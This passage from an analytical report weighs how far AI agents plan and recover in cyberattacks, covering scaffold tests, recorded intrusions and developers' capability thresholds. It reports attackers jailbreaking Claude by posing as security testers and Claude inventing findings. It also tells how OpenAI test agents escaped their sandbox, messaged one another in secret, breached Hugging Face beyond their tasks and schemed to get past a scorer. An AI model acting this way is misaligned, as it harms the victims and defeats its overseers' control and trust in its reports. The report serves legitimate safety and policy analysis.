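| All of Incalmo | 6 to 9 of 10, depending on the model |

The full system took every key asset in five of the ten networks and some of them in another four. The scaffold mattered more than the model. On a network based on the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, the small model Claude Haiku 3.5 copied every database when it had Incalmo, while the much stronger Sonnet 4 copied only one file when working from the command line.

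In Incalmo, the language model plans the attack and fixed code carries out the steps. In one run, Sonnet 4 broke into a web server that turned out to be a dead end. It then went back, took over a different server, found passwords there and used them to reach the databases. Caldera, an attack tool that follows fixed rules and has a library of over 1,000 actions but no language model, largely failed on the same networks and often attacked its own machine. Caldera also lacked Incalmo's records and routes, so the comparison does not isolate what the model added.

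Still, the designers had made the planning much easier by reducing thousands of possible commands to five choices. The model also did not have to keep track of what it had found. Losing track was a common cause of failure in the attempts that Deng and colleagues studied. Incalmo failed where this help was not enough. Three networks required scans from inside as well as outside, and the models did not seem to take into account that a scan can give different results from different places. In other networks, the model took one asset and stopped, although it could have requested further routes.

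A small, fixed set of tools helps a weak model when it includes everything the model needs, but holds back a strong model when something is missing. This would explain the apparent conflict between Incalmo's results and the university contest that Tang and colleagues studied, where scaffolds with a fixed set of tools did worst. Five tasks were enough for Incalmo because its networks had only known vulnerabilities and no defenders. On Zero Energy, the models had to build some of their own tools.

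### Recognising a flaw and finding one

The security company AISLE has made a similar case about finding flaws. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, AISLE showed some of the flaws the model had found to small, cheap models with public weights. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that these models recovered much of the same analysis, and concludes that the advantage lies in the system around a model rather than in the model. AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* adds that all eight models detected a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including the smallest, which used 3.6 billion parameters at a time.

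*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* points out that the models received the relevant code, detailed context and hints about what to look for. Mythos Preview, by contrast, had to search whole programs.

A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* noticed a further problem. The small models flagged the flaw in 18 cases out of 18 when it was there, but also raised a false alarm in 12 cases out of 18. Suppose that one piece of code in 1,000 has a serious flaw. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged piece really has one is

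$$\frac{0.001 \times 1}{0.001 \times 1 + 0.999 \times \frac{12}{18}} \approx 0.0015$$

So a warning raises the chance from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 670. Eighteen cases are too few for a precise rate, but a model with a similar record would overwhelm its user with false alarms if it searched a large program by itself.

In a comment under *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, Fort replies that these were toy experiments, separate from AISLE's real work. The company's full system has found previously unknown flaws in heavily audited software, and Fort thinks its record matches or sometimes beats that of Mythos Preview. AISLE has an obvious commercial interest in this conclusion, but a good system could plausibly make up for a mediocre model. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes the work involved: choosing which code to examine, analysing it in steps, checking the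 results and discarding false alarms. Designers can program much of that in advance. The same article leaves open whether Mythos Preview is still better at turning flaws into working exploits.

### From a published patch to an attack

An attacker doesn't always have to search for a flaw, because a software company's patch can reveal where it is. The patch changes the faulty code, and anyone can compare the program before and after. In this way, a patch is rather like the hints that AISLE gave its small models. Customers who haven't installed it yet remain exposed.

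Criminals have automated the process of turning patches into exploits. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes a system called exploit_agent, which its analysts found on an exposed server. Markovic's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) explains that the system connects several language models, compares popular web applications before and after a patch, looks for the flaw, drafts an exploit and runs it. Comments in the code were in Russian, and data on the server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets.

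The operators had set the order of the work and the general type of software to examine. The models had to understand each patch and write an exploit for the flaw it fixed, which takes technical skill but is the same type of problem every time. For the later stages, the server held ready-made scripts that could explore a compromised system, guess passwords, install backdoors and delete those left by rival hackers. These scripts are more like a worm's fixed routines than an agent finding its way through an unfamiliar network.

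How much of the attack ran unattended is less clear than some headlines suggest. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes an operation that AI ran with no human involved at any stage. The same article quotes a narrower claim from Google, that the attackers could "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation". Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) similarly quotes the Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee describing automation up to the point of unauthorised access. Google's claim does not cover choosing what to steal, moving deeper into a network or making money from the result.

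Such a system can be useful to an attacker even if it is wrong most of the time. After developers patched two flaws in the programming language PHP on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most of them did not work and that AI had probably written them. An attacker loses very little when an exploit fails, and a single working one may give access to every website that hasn't installed the patch.

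A worm stops working once everyone has patched the flaws it exploits, and somebody then has to write another. By contrast, exploit_agent renews its own methods by turning each new patch into a new exploit, although it still follows its designers' plan.

### Familiar weaknesses, faster attackers

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached a similar view of the wider rise in AI-assisted attacks in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen a sharp increase since September. It blamed software that security firms had built to test their clients' defences and that attackers now combine with cheap models. None of the weaknesses attacked was new, and the agents' tools gave them nothing that a typical attacker could not already get. Good ordinary security practice would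 have prevented nearly all of these attacks.

The NCSC did credit the agents with some advantages over people. They worked faster, searched exhaustively, cost little to run at scale and learned from their failures immediately. Learning from failure is a form of recovery, which neither worm had. Google's analysts also saw such tools change tactics depending on how a target responded. An attack can therefore involve some adaptation even when all its methods are familiar. The NCSC found nothing novel in the weaknesses or the tools, but that finding doesn't cover who or what did the troubleshooting.

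The NCSC's assessment also covered only the attacks it had seen, so it doesn't establish a limit on what the best models can do. A week later, after two models had solved Zero Energy, the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the agency as calling the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". The two posts are compatible if most criminals were using cheaper models on easy targets, or had not yet needed anything better.

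### How far similar targets can take an attacker

These cases support a limited reply to the objection. Fixed programs and pipelines work where targets are alike and fail where they differ in ways the designers didn't foresee. Morris's exploit crashed on the wrong make of computer, Mayhem worked in an artificially simple environment, and Incalmo got stuck when a network needed a second scan from another place. None of these attacks is evidence that a system without general agentic competence could get through a network like Zero Energy.

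An attacker may not need to break into any particular target. If a fixed method works on a fraction $f$ of $N$ possible targets, it will produce about $Nf$ victims, while the chance of getting into any one target chosen in advance is only $f$. If $N$ is 100,000 and $f$ is 0.5 percent, the attacker gets about 500 victims but would almost certainly fail against a particular company. The argument that attackers need general competence is therefore strong for those who need a specific victim, as spies usually do and as those behind the 2025 espionage campaign did, but weak for a criminal who will take money or data from anyone.

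Adaptation also costs more than reusing a fixed exploit, which costs almost nothing to try on one more target. An agent that could get into 60 percent of networks would need about 830 attempts to reach the same 500 victims. Those attempts would cost roughly $140,000 at $168 each, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy.

Attacks on similar targets with known weaknesses have done plenty of harm. The flaw behind the Equifax breach had been public for two months when attackers used it. In August 2026, according to Information Age, attackers used language models to test known flaws in the print-management software PaperCut and compile lists of targets, then attacked hundreds of organisations that ran it. NotPetya did billions of dollars of damage without a language model. So unattended attacks can do grave harm without general agentic competence.

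The reply keeps some force even in mass attacks, because similar targets are never identical. In the example of 100,000 targets, the standard method succeeded against 500. If an agent could troubleshoot its way into 1 percent of the rest, it would add 995 victims, so even a rather poor ability to adapt would nearly triple the total. An attacker with easy targets can therefore do without general competence, but has good reason to want some of it. Vanderlee reports that agents in real attacks now explore several routes and fix their own errors.

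## What the AI and the people each did in recorded intrusions

In every intrusion, people or an AI must choose the target, plan the attack, carry out the steps, correct errors and decide what to do with the access. When investigators call an attack autonomous, they often mean only that an AI carried out most of the steps. That may take little general agentic competence if people do the planning and troubleshooting. Public accounts of four intrusions from 2025 and 2026 are detailed enough to show roughly who did what.

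### The 2025 espionage campaign

The Chinese state-backed hackers whom Anthropic detected in September 2025 targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms that a handful of the intrusions succeeded and estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

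People chose the targets and persuaded Claude to take part by posing as employees of security firms running defensive tests. Claude then explored the targets' systems, looked for flaws and wrote exploits. A person had to approve the move from exploring to attacking, the use of stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and the final choice of data to take. When Anthropic announced the case, it said people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

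The approvals took little time. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database and the operator spent five to twenty minutes, so the person accounted for between 1 and 14 percent of the working time across the two examples. But time is a poor measure of competence, since a person who takes ten minutes to reject a dead end may contribute more than an AI does in hours of scanning.

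It is hard to tell how much of the planning Claude did. Anthropic describes Claude as breaking a large attack into small tasks for other copies of Claude, but it also describes the hackers' own software as tracking the attack, moving it from one phase to the next and combining the results. Each copy of Claude received a task that looked legitimate by itself, with no explanation of the wider purpose. The software, and the people who wrote it, may therefore have done much of the remembering and ordering that agents struggled with in Deng and colleagues' tests. Still, Claude worked out by itself which stolen credentials opened which services on networks that nobody had mapped for it, and that takes some ability to adapt.

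Claude was less reliable at noticing its own failures. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

An agent can't repair a failure it has recorded as a success. In the earlier example, an agent that repaired four out of five failures completed 72 percent of 32-step chains. If it missed the rest only because it mistook them for successes, a person who pointed them out could in principle help it complete every chain. Some of the recovery in the 2025 campaign therefore came from people, even though Claude ran nearly all the commands.

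People also decided what to do with the access. Anthropic found evidence that the hackers passed it on to other teams for longer operations.

Outsiders could verify very little of this account. Anthropic named no victims, and its report contains none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other security teams could use to look for the same intruders. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected to this omission. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group told Ars Technica that it was hard to believe attackers could get a model to cooperate so well when other users could not.

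The 80 to 90 percent figure is also an inference, which Anthropic based on the pace, volume and pattern of requests. These peaked at several operations per second, faster than any person works, so software must have been issuing them. But speed is weak evidence about who made the choices, since worms are fast too. Anthropic could also see only what the hackers did through Claude. If they planned among themselves or used other tools, the human share of the work was larger than its records show.

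### A credential theft built in under six hours

Google Threat Intelligence Group's report for the third quarter of 2026, published on 8 September, describes an attack in which AI agents collected thousands of login credentials. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that a human attacker, who apparently wanted money, first broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then assembled a group of agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions. According to CyberInsider, the attacker built and launched the operation in less than six hours.

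The instructions were playbooks for scanning other systems and collecting credentials. Without continuous human input, the agents managed the scans, fixed errors as they came up and changed the network addresses they worked from.

The attacker had written down the method before the agents started, so most of the planning was automation by design. However, a playbook in ordinary language specifies less than a worm's code does. It can include an instruction to run a scan without covering every error the scan might produce. The agents decided how to handle those errors themselves, so they had some ability to recover.

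It is unclear from the published accounts whether the agents were fixing mistyped commands or working out why an unfamiliar system had rejected them. They also didn't have to succeed on every system, since an agent collecting credentials from many places can skip a difficult one. Google's analysts saw no new technique in the attack, but thought it mattered because of how quickly and independently the agents combined known ones.

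The accounts also leave out what happened to the credentials afterwards. On a separate server, Google found a system called Recon that could organise and check more than 23,800 stolen secrets. Attackers can evidently automate the sorting of stolen material, as the 2025 hackers did with Claude, but nothing public suggests that the agents decided whether to sell it, use it or demand a ransom.

An espionage group with links to China tried to design an agent that would observe a target, reason about its options and explore the network, but never succeeded in building it. Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved, which may have contributed to the failure as much as the difficulty of the task did. As of September, Google had not seen attackers use AI to find and exploit unknown flaws from start to finish against real targets. The exploit_agent system, which Google Threat Intelligence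 Group described in November, came closer but worked from published patches.

### Five months of preparation at Binance

The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 shows that a major attack can still depend heavily on people. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's own investigation.

The attack began in June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. By then, the attackers knew what the engineer worked on and with whom.

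They used that information to find another way in. In September, someone posing as a project director at a non-existent company approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, including a video call with a supposed chief executive, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October, the attackers used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to start emptying the wallets, draining the first five in four minutes.

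The attackers lost their first foothold, learned from what they had gathered and tried a different approach months later. As far as the public record shows, people did this planning and recovery, which took much longer than any of the agents' test runs. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, but North Korea denies the accusation.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that the victim's own AI tool was the only new element. Segal says of the other steps that "none of it required a model". Segal's company sells software for detecting suspicious behaviour in video calls, so it has an interest in drawing attention to fake interviews, but Segal's account fits Binance's timeline.

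Segal's point is about what the attack required. The attackers may still have used AI on their own computers, for instance to write messages to the second engineer, and Binance could not have seen it. Binance also has not made clear how much the internal tool did. The tool could have made a series of decisions, or it could simply have had access to something the attackers wanted, in which case it needed no more competence than any program with the right permissions.

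### The breach that nobody ordered

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, it announced that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company's AI-assisted monitoring had caught the intrusion, but the company didn't know who was behind it. Five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

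OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, the agent has to exploit a specified software flaw in a practice program and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. People had asked the agents to hack, but only the practice programs. OpenAI describes the attack on Hugging Face as an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve their tasks.

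Many of those tasks may have had no solution. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898, and some of the specified flaws probably can't be exploited at all. These 198 tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other task to come up:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

The agents kept working when the intended method failed, and their search for another method took them out of the sandbox.

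The agents shared an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI meant to keep them apart, but some noticed traces of others in the service and began using it to exchange messages. They then exploited a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about their test, and found credentials that its users had left exposed online. By 11 July, they had used a malicious dataset to run commands on one of Hugging Face's servers. In less than 13 hours, they went from that server to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of computers managed as one system). They also copied four private code repositories.

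According to The Decoder, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis, or one every 12 seconds. The variety of systems is more revealing than the speed. The agents moved from a package service to a public website, then to production servers and internal networks, without a preset route.

Some of this was more familiar to the agents than it looks. OpenAI had trained the main model while earlier agents were already using the package service to exchange messages and reach the internet, so the new agents may have learned in training that the service was worth trying. OpenAI blocked the known routes after the earlier agents caused an outage in early July, and the new agents adapted by finding others. Hugging Face's internal network is a better test of how the models handle an unfamiliar system, since nothing suggests that they had trained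 on it.

### Evidence that no person directed it

OpenAI has an interest in showing that none of its staff ordered an attack, but Hugging Face's investigators reached a compatible view. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical analysis, said in a Fortune article (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been mapping out what it could do. However, Hugging Face's logs record only what the attacker did on its systems, so they can't rule out an instruction given somewhere else.

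Independent investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, provide better evidence. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the attack on Hugging Face to projects that the agents had organised among themselves. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but many joined anyway because they expected the results to help the group.

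OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version of the investigation, and the investigators couldn't run the main model themselves. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. Even so, they would have been unlikely to miss a human order that hundreds of agents were following.

People contributed by not stopping the run. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in the test environment. Staff linked it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages, but advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. They could have prevented the attack that followed, but they didn't plan it or help with it. How competent the agents were is a separate question from what an attack that no person planned means for arguments about loss of control.

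### Competence in a crowd

METR counts about 1,200 agents that used the message board and about 700 that took part in the attack, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. One agent became a coordinator and, while active, sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. The agents that received its assignments often passed parts of the work to others. Among 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that originated with the coordinator.

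The agents divided the work in the same way during the attack. One agent found the first way to extract information from Hugging Face, another reproduced it and shared the result, and hundreds then switched to the attack. A different agent was the first to run commands on Hugging Face's servers.

Having many agents can make up for each one's limited skill, as having many copies does for a worm. If each of 700 agents had a 1 percent chance of finding the next step, and they searched independently, at least one would find it 99.9 percent of the time. The others could then copy it. Agents that share ideas don't search independently, so this calculation overstates the benefit. Still, the breach is stronger evidence of general agentic competence in the group than in any one agent. An attacker who can afford hundreds of agents may not care about the difference. OpenAI credits the main chain of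 the intrusion to a single instance of its research model, which would mean that at least one agent was highly capable alone. METR's account, however, attributes the discoveries to more agents.

The differences between models suggest that general abilities mattered. OpenAI's research model, which carried out most of the intrusion, was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol but had been trained for persistence and for working with other agents, among other things. GPT-5.6 Sol's agents played a smaller part. One reproduced an exploit that another agent had already found, and Hugging Face's systems then blocked its attempts to go further. This fits GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on the Zero Energy range. The comparison between the two models isn't controlled, because they may also have differed in other training and in how many agents took part.

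The agents' judgement about the whole project was much worse than their execution of its parts. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to generate the hidden text for any ExploitGym task. They didn't simply submit it, because they assumed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained by cheating. METR understands that OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without involving Hugging Face.

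METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI's account puts more weight on a search for solutions. If METR is right, hundreds of agents spent days on an elaborate plan to get around an obstacle that didn't exist. They also failed to find a general way around the scorer during the period METR studied. Checking whether the obstacle existed would have been awkward, because an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, but some agents were willing to sacrifice their own tasks for riskier experiments. Evidently, an agent can recover well from failed steps without questioning why it is taking them.

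### Dividing the work

The table sets out who did each kind of work, as far as the public accounts allow.

| Kind of work | Espionage campaign, 2025 | Google's credential theft, 2026 | Binance, 2026 | Hugging Face, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | People | A person chose the first victim; unclear for the rest | People | Agents |
| Planning the attack | People, their software and Claude | Mostly a person, through playbooks | People | Agents |
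| Carrying out the steps | Mostly Claude | A person broke in; agents did the rest | People, with the victim's AI tool in one step | Agents |
| Correcting errors | Claude during the work; people checked its claims | Agents, for problems of unknown difficulty | People | Agents |
| Deciding what to do with the access | People | Not reported, probably a person | People | Agents |

The first and last rows are poor tests of the AI's competence, because someone who sets out to spy or steal will usually want to choose the victim and decide how to use the proceeds, however capable the AI is. The misuse argument already assumes that a person supplies the aim. The rows on planning and correcting errors are more informative, because an attacker would gladly hand those tasks to an AI that could do them well.

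By that standard, the Hugging Face breach is clear evidence of general agentic competence, at least in a large group of agents. The espionage campaign is partial evidence. Claude explored unfamiliar networks and adapted to what it found, but people and conventional software helped with the planning, and people had to catch its false reports. Google's case mainly shows speed, along with some recovery that nobody has described in detail. The Binance theft shows neither speed nor general competence in an AI, although the attackers themselves were patient and skilled.

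Ten months of progress is only one of several differences that could account for the contrast between the espionage campaign and the Hugging Face breach. The models were newer in 2026, but OpenAI's agents also had large computing budgets and fewer safeguards, and they could share what they learned. The 2025 hackers had to hide their aims from the model they were using, and they may have kept the approval steps for their own reasons, such as avoiding detection.

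Four cases also can't show how common any of this is. An intrusion becomes public only if somebody detects it, investigates it and chooses to publish, and companies have more reason to publish when AI has done something new. Suppose that AI does most of the work in 5 percent of intrusions, and that companies are ten times as likely to report those as any others. They would then make up about 34 percent of reported intrusions:

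$$\frac{0.05 \times 10}{0.05 \times 10 + 0.95 \times 1} \approx 0.34$$

Other gaps in reporting have the opposite effect. Anthropic could observe the 2025 campaign because the hackers used its service, but attackers can run open-weight models on computers that no developer monitors. SiliconANGLE reports that Google suspects a group linked to China of doing this inside cloud systems the group had broken into. An agent may also leave no public case if it is capable enough to avoid notice or so incompetent that it fails at the first step.

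Even a detected attack may reveal little about who made the decisions. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events but couldn't tell which model had attacked it. If OpenAI had not come forward, most readers would probably have assumed that a criminal had chosen the target and sent the agents after it.

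## How AI developers define dangerous cyber capability

Developers have to judge what a model could do in an attack before anyone has used it in one, so the largest companies publish *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they say they will apply stronger safeguards. Most thresholds are brief misuse arguments. They name an ability that people could use to do grave harm, and they commit the developer to making that harm harder to cause. The wording often shows whether the developer expects the attacker or the model to do the planning and troubleshooting.

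### Biology thresholds describe an adviser

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) quotes three early biology thresholds. Google DeepMind's was a model that could significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats. OpenAI's covered helping an expert develop a new kind of threat and helping anyone with basic training create one. Anthropic's compared the risk from a model with the risk already posed by search engines and textbooks. All three describe uplift, in which a person makes the weapon and the model improves that person's chances.

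OpenAI's later *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses similar wording. A model reaches the High level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It reaches the higher Critical level if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention. Automation is therefore a criterion in biology too, but only at the Critical level.

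OpenAI's tests for the High level also assume that a person does the work. The company thinks a lack of laboratory skill, especially in troubleshooting, is the main obstacle for novices, and it tests models with written questions about experiments that have gone wrong. GPT-6 Astra scored about 56 percent on 322 virology questions, above OpenAI's warning level of 31 percent, which is roughly what a virologist at the 80th percentile would score. A model that passes can diagnose a failure, but only after somebody has noticed and described it.

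### From faster attackers to automated attacks

At least one early cyber threshold also measured how much a model helps attackers. OpenAI (2023) set out its thresholds in the beta version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that the beta included a measure of productivity. A model would meet it by making attackers more than twice as fast at key tasks while they still ran the operation themselves.

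Karnofsky proposed six thresholds in December 2024, which he called tripwires. To qualify, an ability had to create a real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. Two tripwires concerned chemical and biological weapons, one concerned persuasion and one concerned AI research. The other two were about cyberattacks:

- a model that could raise a moderately resourced state's hacking programme to the level of the top intelligence services;
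- a model that could dramatically speed up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new vulnerabilities.

Both cyber tripwires involve skilled people using the model. To test for the first, Karnofsky suggested challenging experts like those in a second-tier state programme to use a model to attack consenting organisations in ways that only the best programmes had managed. He thought the case for very high damage was probably weaker for cyber than for some of the other tripwires, partly because a damaging attack needs much more than a vulnerability and a working exploit. The rest includes much of the planning and recovery that agents have since begun to do. Karnofsky's clearest description of a model doing the whole job was in the tripwire for AI research, where it would do all the tasks of a top company's research teams.

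OpenAI dropped the productivity measure in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* explains that OpenAI also reduced the number of levels from four to two, keeping only High and Critical. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI says a model can do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-secured targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

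A model reaches Critical by meeting either of two conditions:

- The *exploit condition* is that it can find and build working zero-day exploits, of all severity levels, in many well-secured critical systems without human intervention. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.
- The *strategy condition* is that it can devise new strategies for attacking well-secured targets and carry them out from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal".

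*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the High level for requiring automation, because AI might make human attackers far more dangerous before it could replace them. The word "including" in OpenAI's text leaves some room for other ways of removing bottlenecks, but both examples in the text involve automation. On a strict reading, the 2025 espionage campaign might not have counted as a fully automated operation, because people approved each major step.

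Some other developers set thresholds that a model could meet without automating attacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) collects the wording that its members, six large AI companies, were using in January 2026. Anthropic's threshold was the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", which covers both helping attackers and automating attacks. Google DeepMind's was called "cyber uplift level 1" and required enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at a severe scale. It did not specify who the attacker was or how much of the work the model did, so either an agent working alone or a very good adviser could meet it.

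The Forum finds that the companies have converged on two basic concerns: a model that helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a system that carries out an entire attack without human intervention. It describes the latter as an operator "capable of planning, executing, and adapting attacks without guidance". That ability is close to general agentic competence, though applied to a single subject.

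### What each threshold presupposes

The table shows one interpretation of who must supply each ability for a model to cross the threshold. Google DeepMind's threshold is left out because its wording doesn't make this clear.

| Threshold | Planning | Recovery | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology High | Person | Person, using the model's diagnosis | Person, with advice |
| Karnofsky, state hacking programme | Mostly trained staff | Mostly trained staff | Staff and model |
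| Anthropic, cyber | Person or model | Person or model | Person or model |
| OpenAI, cyber High, by finding and exploiting flaws | Model, within one program | Model | Model, to unfamiliar software |
| OpenAI, cyber High, by whole operations | Model, across the attack | Model | Model, to reasonably secure networks |
| OpenAI, cyber Critical, exploit condition | Model, within one system at a time | Model | Model, to many well-secured systems |
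| OpenAI, cyber Critical, strategy condition | Model, from the goal alone | Model | Model, using new methods |

None of the cyber thresholds mentions recovery, but a model could hardly automate a long attack without it, because small failure rates compound.

A developer can also set a demanding threshold and then look for the wrong ability. Meta's framework, which Jackson and colleagues reproduce, has a threshold for the automated takeover of a fully patched corporate network. Meta links this threshold to the ability to solve complex capture-the-flag challenges as reliably as a professional. A model could do well on such challenges and still lose track of what it had found in a large network. Meta does list long-term planning over many steps as an enabling ability, but for a different threshold, on automated scams.

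### Finding the stages that hold attackers back

The Frontier Model Forum also describes how companies set thresholds. They imagine a severe outcome, often starting from a past attack such as NotPetya or the Morris worm, and work through the steps an attacker would need to take. They then identify the steps where attackers usually get stuck and test whether a model makes those easier. Because no single test is conclusive, the Forum recommends judging a model on several kinds of evidence.

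Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) developed a detailed version of this method at Google DeepMind in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They drew on more than 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack. They then used records of past intrusions and interviews with experts to identify the bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, money or skill from attackers. Finally, they chose 50 private challenges to test whether a model could reduce those requirements.

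Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of the 50 challenges, including one of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded in 40 percent of its attempts to stay hidden but only about 6 percent of its attempts to exploit vulnerabilities. They suggest that staying hidden depended less on long sequences of perfectly typed commands. In Irregular's 2026 tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but 52 percent on evasion. The challenges were different, but the reversal suggests that Gemini struggled with exploitation partly because it struggled with long sequences of any kind.

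Looking for bottlenecks makes sense as long as a person does everything the model can't. The method is less suitable when one agent covers every stage. If an attacker has $H$ hours a year and stage $i$ still needs $h_i$ hours of human work, then

$$\text{attacks per year} = \frac{H}{\sum_i h_i}$$

Suppose an attack has five stages that take 20 hours each, and the attacker has 2,000 hours a year. Without AI, the attacker can carry out 20 attacks a year. Automating one stage raises the number to 25, and automating four raises it to 100. Automating the fifth saves the same 20 hours per attack as each of the others, but human time then no longer limits the number of attacks, though other constraints such as computing costs still do. Adding up the hours saved at each stage would not reveal this jump.

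The same method can also overstate the danger, because a model may do well at each stage separately and still fail to connect them, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did in Irregular's tests. Rodriguez and colleagues included some simulated networks that required planning and adaptation, and they list autonomous agents as a new kind of risk. However, they reported results for four separate skills, none of which was planning, and allowed the model only 30 commands per challenge, which left little room to recover from mistakes.

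### The first model at OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI had expected its models to reach its thresholds. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that the scores of OpenAI's models on a set of capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27 to 76 percent in about three months. OpenAI said its models were growing more capable partly because they could work for longer without help. It began planning as though each new model could reach High, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High.

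On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. The announcement cited only expert judgement and a few days of internal tests, which had shown large advances in coding and cybersecurity. It included no scores and didn't specify which condition Astra might meet. The announcement was a precaution and did not conclude that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI continued testing Astra but paused internal work on it that didn't meet stricter security rules.

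On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Some of the evidence came from ExploitBench, a test in which a model builds exploits for 41 known flaws in a browser component. Astra scored 100 percent, but OpenAI warns that it may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

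In a more informative test, OpenAI gave Astra real, widely used software and a goal. The model had source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. Human experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or influence the work's direction. OpenAI explains that a researcher normally contributes knowledge, points an agent to a promising area and keeps it from following dead ends. OpenAI deliberately removed these contributions, which are largely the ones the uplift argument leaves to the person.

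Astra broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours. Experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which it did in another 12 hours. It also gained full control of a well-secured operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours. The work required it to plan and recover from setbacks over a long period.

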